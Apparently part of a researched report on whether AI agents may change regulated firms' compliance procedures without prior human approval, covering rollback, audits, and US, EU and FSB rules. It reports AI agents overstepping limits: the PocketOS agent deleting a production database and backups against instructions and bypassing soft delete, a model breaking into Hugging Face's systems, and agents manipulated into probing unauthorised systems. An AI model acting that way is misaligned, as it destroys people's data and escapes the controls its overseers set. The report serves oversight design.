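The wait between stages also has to be longer than the error takes to appear. J.P. Morgan Securities took four months to discover that it had deleted the wrong emails. A staged release with a week between stages would have finished long before anyone noticed.

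### Checking outcomes and stopping

Once a change is live, software can compare its results with what the firm expected, using a measure that the change doesn't control. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank whose AI agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and staff approve each one. The system helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in half a year. A bank that tracks those losses has a good chance of noticing if a new rule makes detection much worse. A retention schedule has no similar figure to track, because wrongly deleting a file does no harm until someone asks for it.

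Totals are good at exposing large errors. If about 500 files normally reach the five-year limit each month and the job selects 5,000, something is probably wrong. But the total would look normal if two of the 500 selected files were under a litigation hold.

A check helps only if it leads to action. Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so a manager who took one minute to decide would have let through another 89,000. A *halt condition* is a limit at which software stops the change without waiting for a person. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, an automatic $2 million limit on them would have stopped the router within about a second. The same problem arises with AI agents. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's warning that their risks can "materialise at great speed", before staff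 are aware or able to intervene.

A strict limit also stops some correct changes. If the deletion job halted whenever the month's total was 10% above average, staff would soon get used to restarting it. A better trigger for an immediate stop is something that should never happen, such as a file appearing in both the deletion list and the hold register.

Switching off an agent may not stop what it started. If it has already changed the retention setting, the records system will keep deleting files every night. The News reports that American banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created. The banks are also testing backup arrangements for loan processing and fraud detection, since shutting an agent down can interrupt those services. Stephen T, an individual respondent to the Financial Stability Board's consultation on AI, asked the Board to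 call for tested deactivation. This is sensible because a firm that first tries its halt procedure during an emergency may find that it doesn't work.

### Restoring a procedure and undoing its effects

Rollback can do harm if circumstances have changed since the old version applied, as it did when Knight's technicians removed the new code. In the retention example, returning to the seven-year period after the new rule takes effect would put the firm in breach for every file between five and seven years old. Suspending the deletion job while keeping the new schedule would usually be safer.

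A firm can restore a setting only if it knows what the setting was. Suppose customer files had retention periods of six, seven or ten years and an agent changed them all to five. The firm could not tell from the new value which period each file had before, so the software must save the old values before making the change. *EvoUndo* (2026), which studies agents that modify their own software, points out that when a language model writes a change, the steps needed to reverse it may be unknown or may depend on the state of the system at the time. A firm could therefore refuse to run any automatic change without a tested way to reverse it.

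Researchers have built several systems for undoing AI agents' actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM plans a *compensating action* for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS lists the steps an agent has taken so that a separate agent can undo them. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect such a recovery only afterwards, and proposes listing the recovery steps for review before the action is approved. This would help someone reviewing the deletion job, because an empty list would clearly warn them that the deletion might be irreversible.

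Rollback tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It distinguishes between correcting what an agent has stored, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or deletion. The last of these is the rarest. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always discard part of an agent's working context but can only partly reverse what the agent has done elsewhere.

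The difference matters for compliance because restoring a procedure affects only what happens next.

| Wrong procedure | What restoring it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes files too early | No more files disappear | Deleted files are gone unless a copy survives |
| Gives too many people access | Nobody else can open the records | People may remember or have copied what they read |
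| Puts wrong figures in reports to a regulator | The next report is right | The regulator has the old report and may have acted on it |
| Tells staff to skip a check on customers | Staff check new customers | Unchecked customers are still on the books |

A firm can take compensating actions for most of the entries in the last column. It can file a corrected report, ask recipients to destroy what they received, or check the customers it missed. These actions take far more work than restoring a document. A corrected report also doesn't remove the first one, and the firm may have to explain both.

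### Making an action reversible for a time

*Delayed deletion*, also called soft delete, works like the locked archive suggested earlier. Software hides a file from staff for a fixed period before destroying it, and an administrator can restore it during that period.

The right length for the delay depends on how long it takes to discover mistakes. J.P. Morgan Securities would have lost its emails even with a 90-day delay, because it discovered the error after four months. With a longer delay, a firm can catch more errors but holds personal data for longer, which the new rule in the retention example is meant to prevent.

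The firm can sometimes avoid this conflict by putting the delay before the legal deadline. If it hid each file 90 days before the five-year date, staff who still needed the file would have three months to say so, and the firm could still delete it on time. This doesn't help with the 11,960 files already past the deadline. The forty files will also still be deleted three months later unless someone compares the hidden files with an up-to-date hold register.

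The firm can delay or limit other actions in similar ways. It can prepare a regulatory report automatically but hold it until shortly before the deadline, so that staff have time to find mistakes. It can give a new group of users access to ten records before opening ten thousand. It can also make new access rights expire after a day unless someone renews them. Limiting access reduces how much information people see before the firm notices a mistake, though it can't recall what they have already seen. *EvoUndo* describes an earlier system, GoEX, that undoes an agent's actions where possible and limits the potential damage where it isn't.

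### Incidents with AI agents

There seems to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent harming a regulated firm by making an unreviewed change. A brief news search could easily miss one, though, and firms have little reason to publicise such failures. In November 2026, Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) stated that no bank had so far been affected by incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The article, a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources, is reassuring about break-ins, but it doesn't cover less noticeable errors such as a wrong retention period.

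The closest match to the deletion example is an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, an AI coding agent working in the test environment ran into a problem with login credentials. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent tried to fix the problem using an access token that was intended for a limited task but had broad permissions. A single command deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume, which the company's founder said took nine seconds.

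Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover several months of data, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that it restored a partial backup with significant gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later.

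Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed soft delete and destroyed the data immediately, so delayed deletion would not necessarily have helped. A delay protects files only if the storage system enforces it for every account the agent can use. Instructions are not enough, because this agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. Backups need separate storage and credentials for the same reason.

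### The change record

When someone finds a wrong change, the firm has to identify everything it affected. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from because the account where they accumulated held positions from several sources. Records should therefore link each result to the change that caused it.

For the deletion job, a useful record would contain:

- the text of the rule and the version of the AI system that interpreted it
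- the old and new settings
- the version of the rule set that allowed the change
- the data the software relied on, including a dated copy of the hold register
- the number of each deleted file and the time of its deletion
- the results of the checks, and the name of anyone who approved or stopped the job

From this record, an investigator could tell whether the forty files were missing from the register when the job ran, or were listed but ignored by the program. The register would need improving in the first case, and the program would need repair in the second. The record should not include the contents of the deleted files, because that would defeat the purpose of deleting them.

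JPMorgan Chase's response to the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms may need to see which person, software service or other agent invoked, approved, configured or supervised an AI agent. Recording the configuration is particularly useful because a wrong change may result from a decision made months earlier. Business Standard reports that banks are also keeping activity records out of their agents' reach. According to The News, this is meant to prevent agents from altering evidence of what they did.

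A log of the command, the token and the time is better evidence of what caused a wrong change than an explanation the model writes afterwards. After the deletion, the PocketOS agent wrote a detailed account of the safety rules it had broken, which the press described as a confession. The model generated that text in answer to a question, and it may not describe what caused the deletion.

### What an audit sample finds

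Errors that pass every automatic check can still turn up when people audit a sample of completed changes. Suppose 300 changes a month run automatically and three of them are wrong. An audit of a random 5% covers 15 changes. The chance that all three wrong ones are among the 285 that nobody audits is

285/300 × 284/299 × 283/298 ≈ 85.7%

The audit therefore has about a 14% chance of including at least one wrong change in a given month. Over twelve months the chance rises to about 84%, since 1 − 0.857¹² ≈ 0.84. The chance of catching a wrong change is this high only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss a fifth of them, as reviewers might, it falls to about 12% in a month and 77% in a year.

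Even the 84% is less reassuring than it sounds, because 36 wrong changes would run over the year and the audit would include only about two of them on average. To have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong change in the first month, the firm would have to audit 189 of the 300 changes, which would remove much of the benefit of automatic execution.

A small audit is much better at showing that a system is often wrong. If 28 of the 300 changes were wrong, as in the earlier estimate based on the trial by Guo and colleagues, a 5% audit would have about a 78% chance of including at least one of them in the first month.

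The value of finding one error also depends on whether the others share its cause. If all 36 wrong changes came from one misreading of a rule, an investigator who found one could use a good change record to find the other 35. If their causes were unrelated, finding one would reveal little about the rest.

A firm can improve its chances of finding a wrong change by auditing risky changes more heavily, which is called *risk-weighted sampling*. Suppose the firm classes 30 of the 300 changes as high-risk and spends 12 of its 15 audits on them, leaving three for the other 270. The table compares this with a purely random sample.

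| Where the three wrong changes are each month | Random: chance in a month | Random: chance in a year | Risk-weighted: chance in a month | Risk-weighted: chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two high-risk, one ordinary | 14% | 84% | 65% | Over 99% |
| All three ordinary | 14% | 84% | 3% | 33% |

Risk-weighted sampling is far better when the firm has judged the risks correctly, but misjudging them makes it far worse. For example, a firm may not know that its AI system lacks access to litigation holds. It may then class deletions under a familiar rule as ordinary and rarely audit them.

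Weighting the audit sample by risk also makes the overall error rate harder to estimate. In a random sample, every change is equally likely to be selected, so the share of wrong changes in the sample is a fair estimate for the whole. In the risk-weighted sample, each wrong high-risk change represents 2.5 changes, because the firm audits 12 in 30, while each wrong ordinary change represents 90. Finding one wrong ordinary change could raise the estimated error rate by 30 percentage points.

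Most firms would do better to use both methods. They can do extra audits of risky changes and check a separate random sample to estimate the error rate and test the risk classes. If errors keep appearing among changes classed as ordinary, the classes are wrong. For deletions, auditors also need to finish before the delay expires, while the firm can still restore the files.

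## What regulators require

Where the law requires someone to approve a change first, a firm can't use automatic execution, even if it has good audits and backups. American drug makers face this requirement for their production procedures. Hospitals and brokers in the United States mostly don't, because their rules require prompt, documented changes but don't require anyone to approve each one. Financial firms in the European Union must approve changes to their computer systems, but the law doesn't specify whether a person has to do it.

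A regulator can penalise a firm for breaking a statute or regulation. Supervisory guidance describes what examiners will look for, so a firm should have a good reason for departing from it, but doing so is not in itself an offence. Drafts are not binding. Most of the binding rules on changing procedures were written without AI agents in mind, and most of the documents that discuss agents are guidance or drafts.

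### Medicines: binding rules

In the United States, 21 CFR 211.100(a) requires drug makers to have written procedures for production and process control. The departments concerned must draft, review and approve these procedures, "including any changes", and the quality control unit must also review and approve them. The regulation doesn't explicitly require approval before a change takes effect. But the next paragraph requires staff to follow the written procedures and justify any deviation, so staff who followed an edit that the quality control unit had not approved would be deviating from the approved version.

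Other provisions make it very hard to defend using an AI system as a firm's quality control unit, even though the regulations define that unit as "any person or organizational element" that the firm designates, which might seem to allow software. Under 21 CFR 211.68(b), a firm's computer controls must ensure that only authorized personnel change master production records, the documents that set out how to make each product. 21 CFR 211.186 also makes separation of duties a legal requirement for these records, since one person must sign each record and a second must independently check and sign it.

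FDA has already applied its rules to AI-written documents. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article in a pharmaceutical trade magazine, describes an April 2026 warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes that unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. A warning letter gives the agency's view and is not a court ruling. The citation concerned the inadequate review, so the letter does not show that FDA prohibits using AI to draft such documents.

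Software can make adjustments within an approved procedure. If the quality unit approves a procedure under which a mixer runs for 20 to 30 minutes, software that chooses 24 minutes is following the procedure. If the software raises the upper limit to 35 minutes, it has changed the procedure, and the quality unit has to approve the change. A drug maker that wants more automation can ask the quality unit to approve wider limits, provided it has evidence that the product is sound throughout the range.

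Medical device makers have a similar duty. Since February 2026, FDA's quality rules for devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires the function that first approved a document to review and approve any change, unless the firm designates another function with access to the relevant background information. In the retention example, a reviewer who could not open the hold register would arguably not meet the access requirement. A predetermined change control plan does not remove this duty, because it determines which changes need a new submission to FDA, not who in the firm approves a document.

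The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) contains much the same provision. The guide interprets binding directives, and inspectors use it as their standard. Under Chapter 4, appropriate and authorised persons should approve, sign and date any document that contains instructions, and the document should have a defined effective date. If an AI agent rewrote a cleaning instruction and put it into force overnight, the manufacturer would have an instruction that no authorised person had signed.

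Annex 11 of the guide, on computerised systems, is less specific about the role of people. It requires changes to a system or its configuration to be controlled and to follow a defined procedure. That procedure could include an automatic step, at least for minor settings. A European drug maker may therefore have more freedom to automate changes to a setting than to the written instruction it implements. If the two have to match, someone must still sign the revised instruction before the setting changes.

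### Medicines: the draft annex on AI

In July 2025, European regulators published a draft Annex 22 to the same guide, which would be its first annex devoted to AI. The draft covers only models that don't learn during use (static) and always produce the same output from the same input (deterministic). According to Drapeau, it excludes generative AI and large language models and states that firms should not use them in critical GMP applications, meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In non-critical work, qualified staff would be responsible for confirming that each output is suitable for its purpose.

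Editing a procedure could count as either a critical or a non-critical use. Suppose a language model writes a new cleaning instruction and a trained employee checks every step against the source documents. The manufacturer could argue that the model only helped with paperwork. If the model put the instruction into force itself, it would be changing how staff clean equipment that touches the product, which would be difficult to call non-critical. The draft does not use the word "agent", but the same exclusion would cover an agent built on a language model.

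Draft Annex 22 also covers the people who check a model's output. If a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly, it should describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process. Staff may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is. Drapeau infers that a firm has to prove more about its reviewers when it can prove less about its model. He suggests testing whether reviewers can spot a fabricated reference, or an altered fact when they are short of time, and repeating the test whenever the supplier updates the model. A manufacturer could use the planted errors described earlier for these tests.

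Under another clause, a model's pass mark should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured how often their staff get that process wrong, so they would have trouble applying the clause. A firm replacing its reviewers with a rule set would have the same problem.

The exclusion of language models may not last. The consultation closed in October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported that respondents supported allowing generative AI. On 30 June and 1 July 2026, the agency held a workshop on guardrails that might let manufacturers use it, depending on the risk. Drapeau takes this as a sign that the agency is reconsidering, though he acknowledges that this is his own interpretation. As of 11 August 2026, the annex was still a draft, and the inspectors' working group aimed to send the European Commission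 a final text in the last quarter of the year.

A softer annex would let manufacturers use language models in more kinds of work, perhaps including drafting critical procedures. But an authorised person would still have to sign the result unless Chapter 4 also changes.

### Health data

The HIPAA Privacy Rule governs how American health insurers, hospitals and most other health care providers use patients' information. Its requirements for changing procedures, in 45 CFR 164.530(i), depend on why the organisation is making the change and what it has told patients.

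When a change in the law makes a procedure out of date, the organisation must promptly document and implement a revised one. A hospital that leaves a necessary change in an approval queue for months may be breaking this rule, which gives the argument about delay legal support.

A different duty applies when a hospital changes a practice described in its privacy notice, the document that tells patients how it uses their information. Suppose the notice promises patients copies of their records within 15 days, and an AI system finds that the law allows 30 days and proposes the longer period. The hospital must revise the notice and wait for the revision to take effect before applying the new period. If the AI system changed the setting immediately, the hospital would break the Privacy Rule even though 30 days is lawful. Even after the revision, the 15-day promise would still cover information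 collected under the old notice, unless the hospital had reserved the right to change its practices.

The hospital can change other procedures at any time, as long as the new version complies with the Privacy Rule and the hospital documents it before it takes effect. The record can be electronic, and the hospital must keep it for six years.

None of these provisions requires a person to approve the change. The organisation must appoint a privacy official responsible for developing and implementing its procedures, but the official does not have to sign each edit. Software could meet the documentation duty by saving the new version before activating it, and the notice duty by checking whether the edit affects anything in the notice and, if so, waiting for the effective date.

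The first check is harder to automate than the second. Comparing two dates takes one line of code, but deciding whether an edit materially affects the notice requires interpreting both texts, since the notice and the procedure may describe the same practice in different words. A cautious hospital would send any change that might affect the notice to the privacy official and let the software handle the rest.

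### Finance: binding rules

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires American brokerage firms to keep written procedures for supervising their staff. When securities laws, FINRA's rules or a firm's own supervisory system change, the firm must promptly amend its procedures and tell the staff concerned. The rule does not state who must approve an amendment.

The omission is noticeable because Rule 3110 explicitly requires a person for other tasks. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor who has passed FINRA's qualifying exams, must review the firm's securities transactions and record that review in writing. The firm must also assign a principal to supervise each type of business. If an automatic edit removed a necessary check, the firm's procedures would no longer be reasonably designed to achieve compliance. That alone would be a breach, even though nobody had to sign the edit.

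FINRA Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance procedures. The certificate covers the process for modifying procedures, not each modification, so a chief executive could in principle certify a process in which a rule set approves small edits. She would need to know what the rule set allows and how the firm tests it, so the argument from accountability applies here too.

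The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to ensure that all changes to their information and communication technology, including software, hardware, systems and security parameters, are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". In the retention example, changing the period in the records system from seven years to five would count, but rewriting the sentence in the schedule would count only if software reads the schedule directly.

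A firm must therefore have an approved change before it implements one, but the article doesn't specify that a person has to give the approval. It can be read in two ways:

- Someone with authority decides on each change, as in a traditional change board. This fits the ordinary meaning of "approved" and is the safer assumption.
- Management approves the change process, including a rule set, and a change that passes the rule set counts as approved. In support of this reading, the article calls for an approach based on risk assessment and requires the appropriate lines of management to approve the process as a whole.

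The second reading is more persuasive for a small, reversible change, such as locking an overdue file, than for a deletion job. A firm would be wise to ask its supervisor before relying on that reading.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 sets more detailed rules that limit what the firm can automate under either reading. The function that approves a change must be independent of the functions that request and implement it. An AI agent that proposed, approved and installed a new retention period would not meet this requirement. A separate approval program controlled by another department might meet it, if the agent could not alter the program. The firm also needs a fallback procedure for aborting a change or recovering from one that goes wrong.

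The same regulation requires firms to have safeguards for emergency changes and to document, reassess and approve those changes after implementing them. So European law already accepts that some changes will take effect before the normal approval. If the firm's AI system found that outsiders could read the 12,000 identity documents, it could lock the files at once under an emergency procedure, and a person could approve the lock the next morning. The firm could hardly use this procedure for routine deletions, because later approval cannot restore a deleted file.

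### Finance: guidance on AI agents

Financial supervisors have begun to address AI agents directly, though mostly in documents that create no new duties. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists action without human approval as a risk and suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight, how to track an agent's actions and how to limit what the agent can do. FINRA presents its existing rules as technology-neutral. If a firm uses generative AI in its supervisory system, its procedures may need to consider the model's reliability and accuracy.

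On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose decisions are not binding, published 12 practices for adopting AI. The final version is firmer about agents than the draft of 10 June. That draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offered several methods of human oversight. A person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim, or step in only when needed, for example when the system's confidence is low. For agents, the draft suggested defining which actions to prohibit and which need approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope.

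CNA reports that, in the final version, the Board calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Both versions tie the intensity of oversight to the same five factors. *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, lists them as materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft already included approval checkpoints, so the Board has made them more prominent but has not called for approval of every change. This is compatible with the trade body GFMA's request that human oversight not be compulsory in all circumstances.

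The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA reports that it now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A firm therefore can't rely on an agent to ask about a lawsuit before deleting old files, as a new clerk might, so it has to write the exception for litigation holds into the rule set.

An agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the final report as described in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An agent approved for drafting should therefore not keep that approval automatically once it gains access to the records system. One of the Board's case studies, described in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), also bears on what an approval should cover. In testing, a large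 life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no right to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

The June draft defines effective oversight as giving people enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It says firms should reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, and should investigate when people approve every recommendation unchanged or constantly override an agent. Staff who did not design the system should monitor it after deployment. The draft also says that software may have to do some of the monitoring, but that the firm and its people remain accountable.

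In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees US national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their guidance on managing the risks of models, and withdrew its own 2011 guidance (OCC, 2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

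On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for examiners that covers both human validation and automatic execution. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term the federal government now uses. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Law firms, which have an interest in selling such advice, still tell banks to study it. The advice is reasonable because examiners may use the framework when they visit.

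Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest, as tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the highest, covers systems that have significant autonomy and could harm customers or finances. The tiers reflect seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and where the system came from.

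In the retention example, these factors would put a tool that only drafts a sentence for the schedule near the low end of the risk range and an agent that deletes identity documents without asking near the high end, even if the agent's program is very simple. The OCC gives the example of a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Steptoe adds that changing an agent's permissions can alter its risk even if the model stays the same.

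The OCC's AI supervisory framework accepts both approval before an action and monitoring during it. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt an action, and large volumes of approvals can undermine their oversight. An examiner might therefore view a bank less favorably if it sends every reworded sentence to one overworked officer than if it sends that officer only the high-risk changes.

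The Monetary Authority of Singapore takes a similar approach in guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, then match their controls, including human oversight, to the rating. An agent that changed procedures without review would presumably score high on reliance.

### The EU AI Act and the GDPR

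Two European laws are well known for protecting people from unsupervised machines, but a tool that edits compliance procedures often falls outside both.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not generally require them to approve each output first. It requires prior confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

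Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III of the Act lists purposes such as screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Comparing a retention schedule with a new rule is not on the list. A system that does this would fall under Annex III if it also made one of the listed decisions, for example by scoring loan applicants under a lending procedure it has just rewritten. If an agent substantially modifies a separate high-risk system, the bank may take on the legal duties of that system's provider.

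The high-risk duties have also not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A general rule, such as a new retention period, is not itself a decision about any one customer, but it can lead to such decisions. If an agent rewrote a procedure so that software closed the account of every customer with an expired passport, each closure could fall under Article 22, regardless of who wrote the procedure. The firm would then need a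 legal basis such as a contract or explicit consent, and in those cases the customer could ask for a person to intervene.

Adding a token reviewer does not avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions (Article 22). In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A reviewer who approves every account closure without looking at the customer's circumstances would give the firm little protection.

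### The answers by instrument

The last column answers whether a person must approve a change to a procedure before it takes effect.

| Instrument | Duty | Status | Must a person approve first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 211.100(a), US medicines | The quality control unit reviews and approves procedures and changes | Binding | Yes |
| ISO 13485, US medical devices | A suitable function reviews and approves changes to documents | Binding through FDA's rules | Yes, in practice |
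| EU GMP Chapter 4 | Authorised persons approve, sign and date instructions | Guide to binding law | Yes |
| EU GMP Annex 11 | Changes to systems follow a defined procedure | Guide to binding law | Not expressly |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | No language models in critical uses; qualified staff confirm outputs elsewhere | Draft as of August 2026 | Yes, where staff use a language model's output |
| 45 CFR 164.530(i), US health data | Document changes first; for some, wait for a revised notice | Binding | No |
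| FINRA Rule 3110, US brokers | Amend procedures promptly and tell staff | Binding | No |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 9 | Test, assess and approve ICT changes | Binding | Approval is necessary, but the text does not specify a person |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Consider where agents need human oversight | Guidance | No |
| FSB practices | Set risk-based triggers for human approval | Voluntary | Only when a trigger applies |
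| OCC framework | Examiners consider consequences, autonomy and oversight | Examiner guidance | No, though risky uses may warrant it |
| Singapore guidelines | Match oversight to impact, complexity and reliance | Proposed in November 2025 | Depends on the risk rating |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee and stop high-risk systems | Binding, with duties from December 2027 | Usually does not apply |
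| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions about individuals | Binding | Usually does not apply |
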